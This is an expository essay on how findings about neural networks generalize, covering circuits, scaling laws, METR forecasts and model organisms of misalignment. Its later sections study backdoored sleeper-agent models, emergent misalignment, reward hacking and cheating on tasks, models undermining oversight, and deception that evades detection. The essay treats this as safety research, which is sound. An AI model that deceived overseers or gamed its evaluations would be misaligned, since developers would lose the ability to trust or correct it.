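Strong 1-back heads appeared at about the same time in all four sizes, after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. One curve fitted to all the networks accounted for 95% of the variation in the highest score. Training curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between networks of different sizes. But any two curves that start low and rise once will correlate well, so the narrow window in which the heads appeared is better evidence of regular timing. Within that window, scores in larger networks rose slightly earlier and more steeply, and reached higher values.

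The heads' positions were much less regular. In the smallest networks, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 in some seeds and in layer 4 in others. Across sizes, they tended only weakly to form in the middle layers. The positional results also changed when Trott scored the heads in another way, whereas the developmental results didn't. He measured where heads attend but not what they contribute to the output, so the experiment doesn't establish that heads in different networks do the same thing. It also covers only one simple behaviour in one family of networks, and he presents it as the minimum a theory of generalization should be able to handle.

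The seed can affect a network's predictions as well as its parts. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the probabilities that networks with different seeds give to the next token. It measures the difference by averaging log(p/q) over tokens drawn from the first network, where p and q are the probabilities that the first and second networks give to the same token. The average is 0 when the networks agree completely. The networks became more alike early in training and then moved apart. Later the larger ones slowly came together again, but the smaller ones did not. Frequent words and function words such as "the" and "of" converged faster and more reliably than rare words and content words. A result about how one small model treats a rare noun is therefore a poor guide even to a model trained the same way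 with another seed.

### Circuits across training, size and family

Researchers usually analyse a network at the end of its main training, but companies keep training their models afterwards. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked circuits through 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They mainly studied the name-completion task that Li and Janson also used, with "John" as the repeated name and "Mary" as the right answer.

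The circuit works in three steps. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. A second group passes this on and steers the heads of the last step away from "John". The last heads copy the remaining name to the output, while others lower the score of the repeated one. For each step, Tigges and colleagues ablated the proposed heads and expressed the damage as a share of the damage from ablating every head that could have performed the step. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. They stayed stable once the circuit had formed, and were high in every model size from 160 million parameters upwards.

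The heads that carried out the steps changed during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one name-copying head acquired its behaviour after 4 billion tokens and abruptly lost it at 30 billion. A head that continues sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday" weakened late in training, while a head six layers later took over. Circuits tended to have more parts in larger models, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 on four tasks. The smallest model with the name circuit also lacked one type of head that the larger ones used. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow more solutions, and that all their models shared an architecture and a training set.

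*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) examines three models, each with about 1 billion active parameters, at ten points in training. Pythia and OLMo are ordinary transformers trained on different text. OLMoE was trained on the same collection of text as OLMo, but it is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through a few of many alternative feed-forward blocks. In all three, induction heads appeared within about the first 2% of training.

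Xu then compared the heads that did the job when the ability first appeared with those that did it at the end of training, dividing the number of heads in both sets by the number in at least one. The overlaps were 0.33, 0.33 and 0.29. OLMoE's two strongest early heads at first attended to the right token 165 and 156 times as much as chance would predict. By the end of training, those figures had fallen to 3 and 1. In OLMo no heads dropped out, but new ones joined. Ablating some heads that had lost the copying pattern still had an effect, because they had taken over detecting repeated tokens. So part of the apparent turnover is a change of role within the circuit, which a search by attention pattern misses.

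Attention to the first token followed the opposite course. Many heads in trained models give most of their attention to that token, whatever it is, and once a head in Xu's models began to do this, it never stopped. In OLMo the share of such heads jumped from 7.4% to 70.3% between two neighbouring snapshots, while in OLMoE, trained on the same text, it rose gradually. Xu attributes the difference to the architecture. That may be right, but the study includes only one training run of each recipe, so the share might have risen more gradually in OLMo with another seed.

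Comparisons of finished models from different families show partial agreement. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports 52% to 82% structural similarity between arithmetic circuits in the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families, but cautions that claims of universal circuits would need much broader evidence. *What, Where, and How* (2026) examines how much a code model uses the same circuits for different languages. The ranking from more to less sharing was the same across models, but the amount of sharing differed.

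Any such comparison also has to keep the prompts fixed. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports tests on 32 variants of four tasks, for example the name task with three people instead of two. A circuit found on one variant also explained the same model's behaviour on the other in fewer than half of the 136 pairs of variants. Two models may therefore appear to have different circuits only because the researchers used different prompts.

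Function has carried over best between networks, followed by the rough stage of training at which a simple function appears and, for the name task, the sequence of steps. The particular heads have not carried over, even between two stages of the same training run, and exact layers and circuit sizes have carried over only slightly better. This is plausibly because the loss depends on whether some part of the network performs a function, not on which part. That would also explain why the evidence is strongest for functions such as copying, which help on almost any text. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn common tasks before rare ones, so models of different sizes trained on the same data learn the same simple tasks at similar times.

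### Scaling laws

A researcher who can't experiment on a larger model can still measure a property in several smaller ones and extend the trend. The best-known trends of this kind are scaling laws, which usually take the form of a power law:

loss(N) = c + a × N^(−α)

The loss of a model with N parameters is modeled as c + aN^(−α), where c is a floor that the loss would not go below at any size, and a and α are constants fitted to the measured models. Suppose α is 0.1 and a model with 1 billion parameters has a loss 1.0 above the floor. Multiplying N by 10 multiplies this excess by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79, so the excess would be 0.79 at 10 billion parameters and 0.63 at 100 billion. The excess falls along a straight line on logarithmic axes, and researchers extend this line to forecast the loss of larger models. They fit similar curves for the amount of training data and of computation.

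The forecast assumes that α stays the same outside the measured range, that the larger model has a similar architecture and type of training data to the smaller ones, and that its developers train it enough to make use of its size. A shortage of new text or a different mixture of data could break the trend even if the original measurements were accurate.

Loss is a good quantity to extrapolate because it averages over a very large number of tokens, which is also why it varied so little between seeds in *Slicing and Dicing*. But the averaging hides particular abilities. Suppose a skill matters for 1 token in 10,000, and a larger model raises the probability of the correct token in those cases from 0.01 to 0.5. The loss on each of those tokens falls by 3.9, but the average loss falls by only 0.0004, far less than the typical difference between two seeds. A forecast can therefore be right about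 the loss whether or not the larger model has the skill. A smooth loss curve also doesn't imply that internal structure changes smoothly with size, as Roll and colleagues' results for single-layer damage at two sizes showed.

### One year along METR's trend

METR's 50% time horizon measures ability directly. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays skilled people to attempt each task and times them, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success by how long the task takes people. The horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. The model's chance on individual tasks of that length can be higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of about that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest.

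METR then plots the horizons against the models' release dates. If the horizon doubles every d days, a horizon of h hours grows after t days to

h × 2^(t/d)

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours. Horizons double 4.1 times a year (365/89) at METR's 89-day doubling time and 1.9 times a year (365/196) at its 196-day doubling time. The table also includes a fit from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary source that tracks METR's published data.

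| Doubling time | Models covered | Growth in one year | 12 hours becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Since 2024 | About 17 times | About 206 hours |
| 129 days | Since 2023 | About 7 times | About 85 hours |
| 196 days | Since 2019 | About 3.6 times | About 44 hours |

The same data thus support a forecast of roughly one working week or five, depending on the year in which the fitted line starts. The statistical uncertainty within a single fit is smaller. Metavert gives a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days around the middle figure, which gives a forecast of about 60 to 137 hours.

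The starting point has also changed. METR first reported about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, then lowered the figure to about 12.0 after correcting a curve-fitting mistake on 3 March 2026. The correction lowers every forecast by 17%, which matters much less than the choice of doubling time. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, the new estimates for 14 models mostly stayed within the old margins of error.

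The tasks set a harder limit. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable on that set because it contains too few long tasks that the best models fail. A model on the trend line would go from 12 hours to 16 in 37 days at the fastest rate in the table and in 81 days at the slowest, so the tasks could not check any forecast in the last column. METR obtained widely different horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol by scoring its cheating in three ways, which shows how little the data constrain estimates at that length.

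Equal steps in time horizon may not reflect equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but the assumption nearly held elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models that crossed the range from 2 to 30 minutes would have seemed to improve faster than they did, and a line fitted through them would be too steep.

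An exponential curve also never levels off, and the data can't show where growth will slow. METR chose the exponential because it fitted models from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR rejects the S-shaped logistic curve because it has seen no slowing, but the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential. METR notes that small differences in the data would then lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

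Unlike a scaling law, the trend plots ability against time, which doesn't itself cause ability. Companies changed size, data, training methods and computing power together from one model to the next. Extending the line assumes that these will keep changing at the same combined pace, but recent evidence indicates that the pace varies. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR studied Anthropic's internal data and concluded in November that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in the company's own research. If the faster pace lasts, the older doubling times are too long.

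Evidence from ordinary work suggests the opposite error. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data on its own research tasks to argue that the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. He thinks the chart favours tasks that a program can grade. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities are still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring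 philosophical arguments.

Exponential growth on tasks with checkable answers has continued from one generation of models to the next, but the rate has changed. A range of doubling times is a better forecast for the coming year than a single figure, and it applies to work that resembles METR's tasks. For work that depends on judgement, nobody yet has a trend long enough to extrapolate.

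## From present models to future AI systems

Researchers can use a trend like METR's to forecast the length of the tasks that next year's models will complete, because METR has measured that length in one model after another. They have no such trend for failures that nobody has observed yet, which include some of those that most worry AI safety researchers, such as a system that pursues a goal its developers never intended and hides that goal from them. To study such a failure in advance, researchers deliberately give a present-day model the fault and experiment on it. They call this model a model organism, after the mice and flies that biologists study.

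### Giving a model a fault

Researchers call a model misaligned if its goals or behaviour conflict with what people intend. They usually produce such a model by fine-tuning, which means training an already trained network further on a much smaller set of examples. If the examples show misaligned behaviour, fine-tuning shifts the weights towards reproducing it. Researchers can also write a misaligned goal or behaviour into the prompt, or alter one stage of a normal training procedure and see whether misalignment develops.

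Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic argued for this method in *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023). They wrote that there was hardly any strong evidence about dishonest AI systems. Ordinary testing was unlikely to supply it, since a model that deceives well will also pass a test for deception. Researchers who build deception into a model know it is there, so they can check whether a detection method finds it and whether further training removes it. They can also vary the training, for instance how often it rewards the wrong behaviour, and record which conditions produce the deception.

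One example in the proposal concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way that the people who set the score didn't intend. Suppose the person rating a model's answers prefers short ones and doesn't know Spanish. A model with this information could get a high rating for a Spanish translation that is short and wrong. Hubinger and colleagues wanted to begin such demonstrations with a lot of help, e.g. by describing the rater in the prompt, and then gradually remove it. The amount of help a model still needs would give a rough idea of how far ordinary models are from failing in this way.

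The conclusion that a demonstration supports depends on how much the experimenters did to produce the fault. If the fault appears only after they train a model to have it, the demonstration shows that the fault is possible but not how likely it is. If it appears in a setting that merely makes it easy, such as one with an obvious way to cheat, the result is some evidence about its causes. If it appears under a company's normal training, or survives training meant to prevent it, that is evidence that developers will encounter it even when they try to avoid it.

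Hubinger and colleagues also argued that the work would be useful even if it failed, because if such models proved hard to build, alignment would be easier than many had feared. This half of their argument is weaker, because researchers might fail by choosing the wrong method, or because present models lack an ability that later ones will have. Hubinger and colleagues themselves wrote that models probably didn't yet understand their own situation well enough for some of the demonstrations. So although a model organism can prove that an alignment failure is possible, repeated unsuccessful attempts to build one can't rule it out.

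Francis Rhys Ward's *Three types of model organism* sorts model organisms by purpose. Researchers build a worst-case organism to test a safety method, and make its fault as hard to find or remove as they can. They make a natural organism by modestly changing a realistic training procedure, to test whether that procedure could go wrong. With a constructed organism, they try to build the feared system itself by any available means, including training that no company would use.

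In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and others studied a worst case by building models with a concealed fault. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the fault, which persisted most in the largest models. This is good evidence that such training can't be relied on to repair a fault of that sort, but it is no evidence that normal training would create one. Even if a remedy worked on a worst-case model like these, relying on it elsewhere would need an argument, because a fault that arose in another way might resist it.

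### Shared descent and laboratory mice

Biologists study some organisms to draw conclusions about others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026), the US National Institutes of Health named an official set of model organisms in 2000, which included the mouse, the rat, the fruit fly, the zebrafish and a roundworm. These animals are easy to keep and breed, and biologists have bred much of the natural variation out of them so that experiments give similar results in different laboratories.

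Biologists use mice because they are convenient, but shared ancestry is much of what justifies applying the results to people. Mice and humans inherited many of their genes and bodily mechanisms from a common ancestor, and evolution tends to preserve mechanisms that the body depends on. But shared ancestry isn't sufficient. Chimpanzees are much more closely related to humans than mice are, yet HIV doesn't make them ill in the same way, and researchers study chimpanzees partly to learn why.

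The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that neural networks can be model organisms in this sense. Its concern is with networks used as models of animals or people, with which they share no evolutionary history. AI safety researchers use networks to learn about other networks, which are more similar. Successive language models often share a transformer design, large amounts of training text and many training methods, which gives them something like a family resemblance. But evolution conserves vital mechanisms because animals that lose them usually die, whereas a company has no reason to keep an old method once a better one appears. The resemblance may therefore last for a few generations of models and then disappear quickly.

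Biologists also breed animals to have particular illnesses, and these animals resemble a deliberately misaligned model more closely than an ordinary laboratory mouse does. The essay *on model organisms 1*, written by a member of the alignment team at Arcadia Impact, describes how they can mislead researchers. Researchers typically give cancer to a young, otherwise healthy mouse by disabling a single gene. Human cancers vary much more between patients and often occur in old people with weak immune systems. Because the illnesses have different causes, a treatment could cure the mice but fail in patients even if the two species were otherwise alike.

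The essay's author thinks that models engineered to misbehave have similar problems and aren't very representative of a model that became deceptive on its own. Biologists can't rerun the evolution of a species, but AI researchers with enough money can run something like a company's training procedure to test whether it causes a fault. This is a reason to trust Ward's natural organisms more than his constructed ones as evidence about whether a fault will arise.

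### The extrapolator's circle

Researchers experiment on a stand-in only because they can't study the target directly, or can't study it enough. To justify a conclusion about the target, they have to know that the stand-in resembles it in the relevant respects. But if they knew the target well enough to establish this, they could usually answer their question without the stand-in. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*, Trott adds that assuming similarity until someone finds a difference doesn't solve the problem. That assumption would make conclusions easiest to justify where researchers know least.

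Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, shows with a simple equation how much knowledge the inference requires:

Y = c + bX + gWX + v

Here Y is the outcome, X is the intervention, W is another factor that alters the intervention's effect, c is a constant and v stands for everything else. Raising X by 1 changes Y by b + gW. Suppose Y is the percentage of a model's answers that are harmful, X is 1 if the model has had some harmful fine-tuning and 0 if it hasn't, and W is the amount of later training, in arbitrary units. If b is 20 and g is −4, the fine-tuning raises Y by 20 percentage points in a model with no later training and by 0 in a model with 5 units of it.

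A researcher who knows that the target will have 5 units might correct for the difference and predict no effect. Her prediction is right only if g is also −4 in the target. If g is −1 there, the effect is 15 points. The target might also lack the causal connection between X and Y, or contain another one. Khosrowi argues that correcting for a known difference in W helps only if the rest of the causal structure is the same, and that a researcher might have to perform the experiment she hoped to avoid on the target to find out whether it is.

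Steel's solution is to compare the two systems only at the stages where they are likely to differ. His main example is aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould, which causes liver cancer in rats but hadn't been found to do so in mice. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes the same disease, and an experiment on people would have been unethical. Researchers instead compared how the three species break the poison down. The early steps were similar, but in a later step only mice detoxified the product very effectively. The poison also caused the same kind of mutation in living rats and in human cells in the laboratory. The researchers therefore concluded that rats were the better guide to humans, without knowing every step in the human body.

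This is harder to apply to AI systems. Khosrowi calls the aflatoxin case attributive extrapolation, because people had already eaten the poison and developed cancer, and researchers only wanted to know whether one had caused the other. In predictive extrapolation, neither the intervention nor its effect has yet occurred in the target, and he argues that comparing stages helps much less. Predictions about future AI systems are harder still, since researchers have no equivalent of human cells in a dish.

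Researchers can shorten the step from present models to future systems. Hubinger and colleagues suggest repeating an experiment on snapshots from a single training run and on models of increasing size, so that each result has to hold only for a slightly stronger model before researchers can check it again. This works if the failure being studied develops gradually, but not if it depends on an ability that appears between one model and the next, or if a model becomes good at hiding it before researchers have learned to detect it.

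### Emergent misalignment

The best-known test of how faults spread is *Emergent Misalignment*, in which Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering requests for code with insecure code, without telling the user. They then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

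A control model fine-tuned on secure code didn't change in this way. Neither did one fine-tuned on the same insecure code with the requests changed so that the user wanted it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. So the insecure code alone didn't produce the effect, which seems to depend on the assistant harming a user who hasn't agreed to it.

The effect was much weaker when Betley and colleagues applied the method to Qwen, an open model with 32 billion parameters. When other researchers repeated the Qwen experiment, about 6% of the answers were misaligned and only 67% were coherent. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues replaced the code with ordinary text, such as bad medical advice. Up to 40% of their models' answers were misaligned, and 99% were coherent. The effect appeared in three model families and in models with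 as few as half a billion parameters.

It also took a surprisingly small change to the network. Turner and colleagues produced misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter, which adds to one table of weights W the product of a column of numbers u and a row of numbers v:

new W = W + u × v

A table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns contains a million weights, but the adapter needs only 2,000 numbers. It always changes the layer's output along the same direction, and only the size of the change varies with the input. Turner and colleagues found that the network learned the necessary direction rather abruptly during fine-tuning. A fault this small is convenient to study in the laboratory, but one acquired over months of varied training at a company might not be as compact.

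Researchers disagree about whether these results amount to a replication. The 20% came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected. On a larger set, which they fixed before seeing the results, the rate was 5.7%, close to the 5.2% for a GPT-4o fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. Misaligned answers to about 1 question in 20 are still notable when the training examples contained only code. But a reader who knew only the 20% figure would expect far more misbehaviour than the model showed on the larger set.

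Turner and colleagues got stronger results, but their test questions also resemble the training data more closely than those in the insecure code experiments do. In their fine-tuning data, a person asks for advice in English and gets bad advice, and many of the test questions also invite advice in English. The effect can still be called broad, because vitamins and pyramid schemes are different subjects. Going from writing insecure code to recommending a pyramid scheme is a larger step, and the evidence for it is weaker. Together, the experiments support the claim that the effects of narrow harmful training spread, and that they spread more to situations that resemble the training examples.

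This suggests that a language model might apply any trait it learns from narrow examples to other subjects, to the extent that its original training text connects them. Fiction and commentary about AI often treat deception, cruelty and a desire for power as parts of one character, so training a model towards one of them would also strengthen the others. If this is right, other traits should spread in the same way as misalignment. The effect could still be harmful, but the outcome would depend on what else the model learned and how varied its fine-tuning was.

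Two later experiments moved closer to the training that companies do. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of reward hacking, which then showed more deception and were more willing to undermine human oversight. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) let a model learn to cheat in programming exercises of the kind the company uses in real training. The model also became misaligned in other ways, and safety training with ordinary conversations corrected its behaviour in conversation but not in agentic tasks. The researchers had first given the model information about ways to cheat, so the training wasn't entirely normal. Still, the experiment ranks well above training a model directly to misbehave on the scale of realism that Hubinger and colleagues proposed.

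Narrow fine-tuning also changes a model's activations on text unrelated to the fine-tuning data, which makes the resulting models unusual. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) gave the same random text to a model before and after fine-tuning and calculated the difference in activations on the first few tokens. When they added this difference to the model's activations, the model produced text resembling its fine-tuning data. They found this in several types of model organism with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including emergently misaligned ones.

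They suspect the cause is overfitting, in which a network adapts too closely to a small and uniform set of examples. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data largely removed the trace. This affects one of the main uses of model organisms, which is testing methods for detecting faults. A method that finds a planted fault may have found the trace of narrow fine-tuning instead. A model that acquired the same fault in a company's much more varied training might have no such trace, and then the method's success rate in the laboratory would be too high an estimate of how well it detects such faults. Researchers can reduce the problem by diluting the training data and by testing detection methods on organisms built in several different ways.

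### Documents about good and bad AI

Emergent misalignment experiments usually test a model straight after the harmful training, but companies go on training their models. The factor W in Khosrowi's equation stands for this kind of difference. OpenAI researchers examined the difference using another source of misalignment. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about AI, including stories of machines that turn on people, and might come to behave like the AI in that text. Tice and colleagues (2026) had tested this by training models on synthetic documents about AI. On multiple-choice questions about AI dilemmas, models trained on documents about badly behaved AI chose the good option about 60% of the time, against about 75% for models trained on documents about well-behaved AI.

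OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a test of such documents in a training procedure more like the company's own. The researchers started with a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini that had finished its general training on text. One copy was then trained on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which an AI faces a choice and acts well. A second was trained on the same number of documents in which the AI acts badly, and a third on none. All three then went through the same reasoning training, which rewards correct results in mathematics, programming and question answering. The researchers left out safety training so that it couldn't mask the effect of the documents.

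| Tests after reasoning training | Likeness to the documents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions about fictional AI dilemmas | Close | The copy that read about good AI did best and the copy that read about bad AI did worst, with smaller gaps than in the earlier study |
| Conversations, including some based on real ChatGPT traffic | Moderate | The two copies that had read documents scored about the same on most tests, and no worse than the copy that had read none |
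| Agentic tasks, such as programming problems that a model can pass only by cheating | Distant | No significant difference between the copies on average |

The exceptions in the conversation tests don't form a pattern. The copy trained on documents about good AI behaved better in a scenario that tempts a model to blackmail someone, but the copy trained on documents about bad AI did better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. OpenAI concludes that further training influenced behaviour outside the subjects of the documents more than the documents did. It suggests that documents of either kind may draw a model's attention to alignment, so that it learns good behaviour more readily later. The documents might also have made the models better at recognising tests, but the researchers didn't measure this.

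The experiment used one training run per condition, so the contradictory results on single tests could reflect differences between seeds. OpenAI also allows that 340 million tokens may have been too few, and that documents introduced earlier in training might have a more lasting effect. The study therefore doesn't refute the hypothesis that stories about AI affect AI. It is better evidence about method, because the earlier result held, though more weakly, on questions that resembled the training documents but not in agentic work. A researcher who had tested only those questions would have expected the same effect in agentic work.

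### Arguments about stronger systems

Hubinger and colleagues hope to learn from their model organisms which conditions make a failure more likely, because a cause that operates in many different organisms is more likely to operate in the next model than any particular behaviour is to appear in it. They don't claim that future models will fail exactly as the organisms do. Ward similarly advises building several organisms by independent methods and trusting the behaviour they share. Pharmacologists use comparable reasoning, and *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* lists it among four strategies for extrapolating from animals to humans. That paper also argues that an inference becomes more reliable the more directly researchers establish that the same mechanism operates in both.

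Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, gave a more general reason for optimism in his 2022 essay *Empirical Findings Generalize Surprisingly Far*. He accepts that larger models acquire abilities that nobody could have predicted from smaller ones. But he argues, with examples from deep learning and biology, that many findings still hold after such changes if researchers consider which version of a finding should carry over and what might prevent it. Induction heads fit his argument because they recur across model sizes and families, although the particular heads that do the copying can change within one training run. Similarly, the finding that the effects of narrow harmful training can spread has held up in models of many sizes, but the 20% figure depends on the model and the questions.

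Some alignment researchers expect almost none of this work to apply to systems much stronger than today's. They argue that the dangerous forms of misalignment depend on abilities that present models have only weakly, such as long-term planning and an accurate understanding of their own situation. A model organism without these abilities might show the same outward behaviour as a stronger system but for a different reason, like a mouse that has the symptoms of a human disease but not its cause. A remedy that worked on it might then fail on the stronger system. These researchers also object that the work concentrates on deliberate deception, although advanced AI could do great harm in other ways.

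OpenAI's documents study gives this view some support, since a finding didn't carry over even to other tests of the same model. But the sceptics face the extrapolator's circle too, because they are also making an assumption about systems that nobody has examined. The dispute depends largely on whether these abilities will develop gradually. If they do, researchers can test each finding in intermediate models. Some people who doubt the present organisms expect more from studying future systems that act more independently than today's but aren't yet far beyond human ability.

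Summerfield and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, raise the earlier problem of whether researchers have described present models correctly. They compare research on AI scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Some of the apes learned many signs, and their trainers reported what looked like sentences. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of his chimpanzee, Nim, he concluded that the teacher's signs had prompted many of Nim's. Summerfield and colleagues think the ape researchers attributed human traits too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory, and they see the same weaknesses in work on scheming.

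If this criticism is right about an experiment, the model misbehaved because the story left it little else to do, and the result doesn't show a tendency in the present model that could grow stronger in its successors. The criticism applies best to single striking transcripts from staged scenarios. It applies less well to the experiments by Betley and colleagues, who compared their model with several controls, or to OpenAI's study, which used matching sets of documents. AI researchers can also repeat a conversation thousands of times with one detail changed, which nobody could do with Nim. Summerfield and colleagues advise researchers to make fuller use of such comparisons and to say in advance what would count as scheming.

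### Faults in models released by 2026

By 2026 researchers could compare some of these expectations with models that the public was using. The clearest match concerns reward hacking. An experiment that Hubinger and colleagues proposed in 2023 would have let a model rewrite the program that scored it, to see whether it learned to do so. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, later cheated on METR's tasks, which is the kind of failure that researchers had planned to induce. METR tested the finished model and not the training that produced it, so the result doesn't confirm any particular account of the cause.

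The evidence on broad misalignment is more mixed. If learning to cheat always made a model generally hostile, a model that cheats as often as GPT-5.6 Sol should also be hostile in everyday use. The OpenAI studies of real conversations cover earlier models, and they mostly describe narrower and much rarer faults than those of Betley and colleagues' GPT-4o. The rates aren't directly comparable, because Betley and colleagues chose questions that invited strange answers, and because companies give their products the safety training that the researchers omitted. That training may suppress the spread of a fault, as it did for MacDiarmid and colleagues' model in conversations but not in agentic tasks. Sheahan and Carroll found a close match between everyday faults and Petri's scores, which would be consistent with a wider spread, but they couldn't tell whether the match reflects a general tendency.

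Other harm has come from behaviour that researchers have studied less with model organisms. For example, Anthropic's models breached real organizations during cybersecurity tests, and a model can cause that kind of damage without a hidden goal. This supports the sceptics' complaint about the narrow focus on deception. The comparison is least informative about deception, the failure that Hubinger and colleagues put first. Researchers can count broken tests and false reports of finished work, but the counts would miss a model that successfully concealed a lasting goal. The model organisms on which they could calibrate a search for such a model may carry traces that it would lack.

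## When a finding about a network is a finding about the world

A model organism stands in for another AI system, so the inference is from one trained network to another. But a scientist who trains a network on hospital records usually wants to learn about illness, so her inference is from a network to something other than a network. She knows that training fitted the network to data about patients, and she has to decide what she can justifiably conclude about the patients from this.

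### Link uncertainty

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main obstacle to understanding a phenomenon through a neural network is link uncertainty, rather than the network's opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of scientific and empirical evidence for the link between a model and the phenomenon. Many philosophers of science think instead that simple models give more understanding than complicated ones, because people can see how a simple model works. On their view, a network with millions of weights might predict an illness well and still teach doctors little about it.

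Her first example is Schelling's model of segregation, in which a counter on a board moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind, and after enough moves the board is segregated. The rule is easy to understand, but for years the model did not explain segregation in any actual city, because nobody had evidence that people move house for this reason. Until studies in the early 1990s supplied some limited evidence, the model gave only a how-possibly explanation, which describes how segregation could arise, rather than a how-actually explanation, which describes the causes that did produce it. It made no difference to anyone's understanding of cities whether a given run used coins or a computer, or which coin moved first.

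Sullivan then compares three networks that are about equally opaque. The first classifies photographs of moles as cancerous or healthy. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous, so the link is strong, at least for white skin, which most of the training photographs showed.

The second, Deep Patient, learned from the records of more than 700,000 patients to predict 78 medical problems. It did badly on uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy to predict. Its developers suspected that doctors test for diabetes so routinely that the number of tests was little help in predicting it. If so, the network's predictions partly reflect doctors' decisions to order tests and are less closely linked to disease.

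The third network guesses sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five photographs of each person in a pair, it correctly picked out the gay one 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its makers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth affect both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But they noted that the network also used grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with those hormones.

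This comparison is good evidence that the link matters, but weaker evidence that opacity doesn't matter, because all three networks are opaque and it can't show what a clearer one would add. People also learned about the weak link in the third case by finding out which features the network used. Sullivan accepts that some knowledge of this kind is necessary. She mentions a classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, a fault researchers can discover by mapping which parts of the image most affect the answer. She claims that such high-level knowledge is enough and that the exact weights don't matter.

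### Replies to Sullivan

In *Digging deeper with deep learning*, Beisbart repeats an objection he made earlier with Räz. They argue that Sullivan doesn't consider how-actually explanations, although understanding why something happened requires one. Deep Patient shows that schizophrenia can be predicted from medical records, but this finding doesn't describe even a possible cause of schizophrenia.

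Her comparisons with simpler programs are also doubtful. There are two common ways to write a program that computes factorials, but users needn't know which one the programmer chose, because they know what a factorial is and could check any answer. Nobody has an independent description of the function that Deep Patient computes. Schelling's model also differs from Deep Patient, since a person who ignores the individual moves still has Schelling's rule to reason with. If a network relies on a quirk in one hospital's records, this is both a fact about how the network works and a gap in its link to disease, so ignorance of how the network works is hard to separate from ignorance of how it is linked to disease.

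Michael Tamir and Elay Shech accept that some details of a network are as irrelevant as the colour of the ink on a map. In *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, a reply to them, Sullivan (2022) reports that they distinguish two kinds of link uncertainty. One is about whether the network has any empirical connection to its target, and the other is about whether the data and the network represent the target that researchers had in mind.

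A network that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia shows why the division is useful. It was very accurate, and it classified patients with asthma as low-risk. Their risk was low because hospitals already gave them special care. The network had found a real connection, but the researchers also wanted help in planning treatment, and for that they needed to know the risk without that care. A doctor who used the network to decide whom to treat first might have put the asthma patients last.

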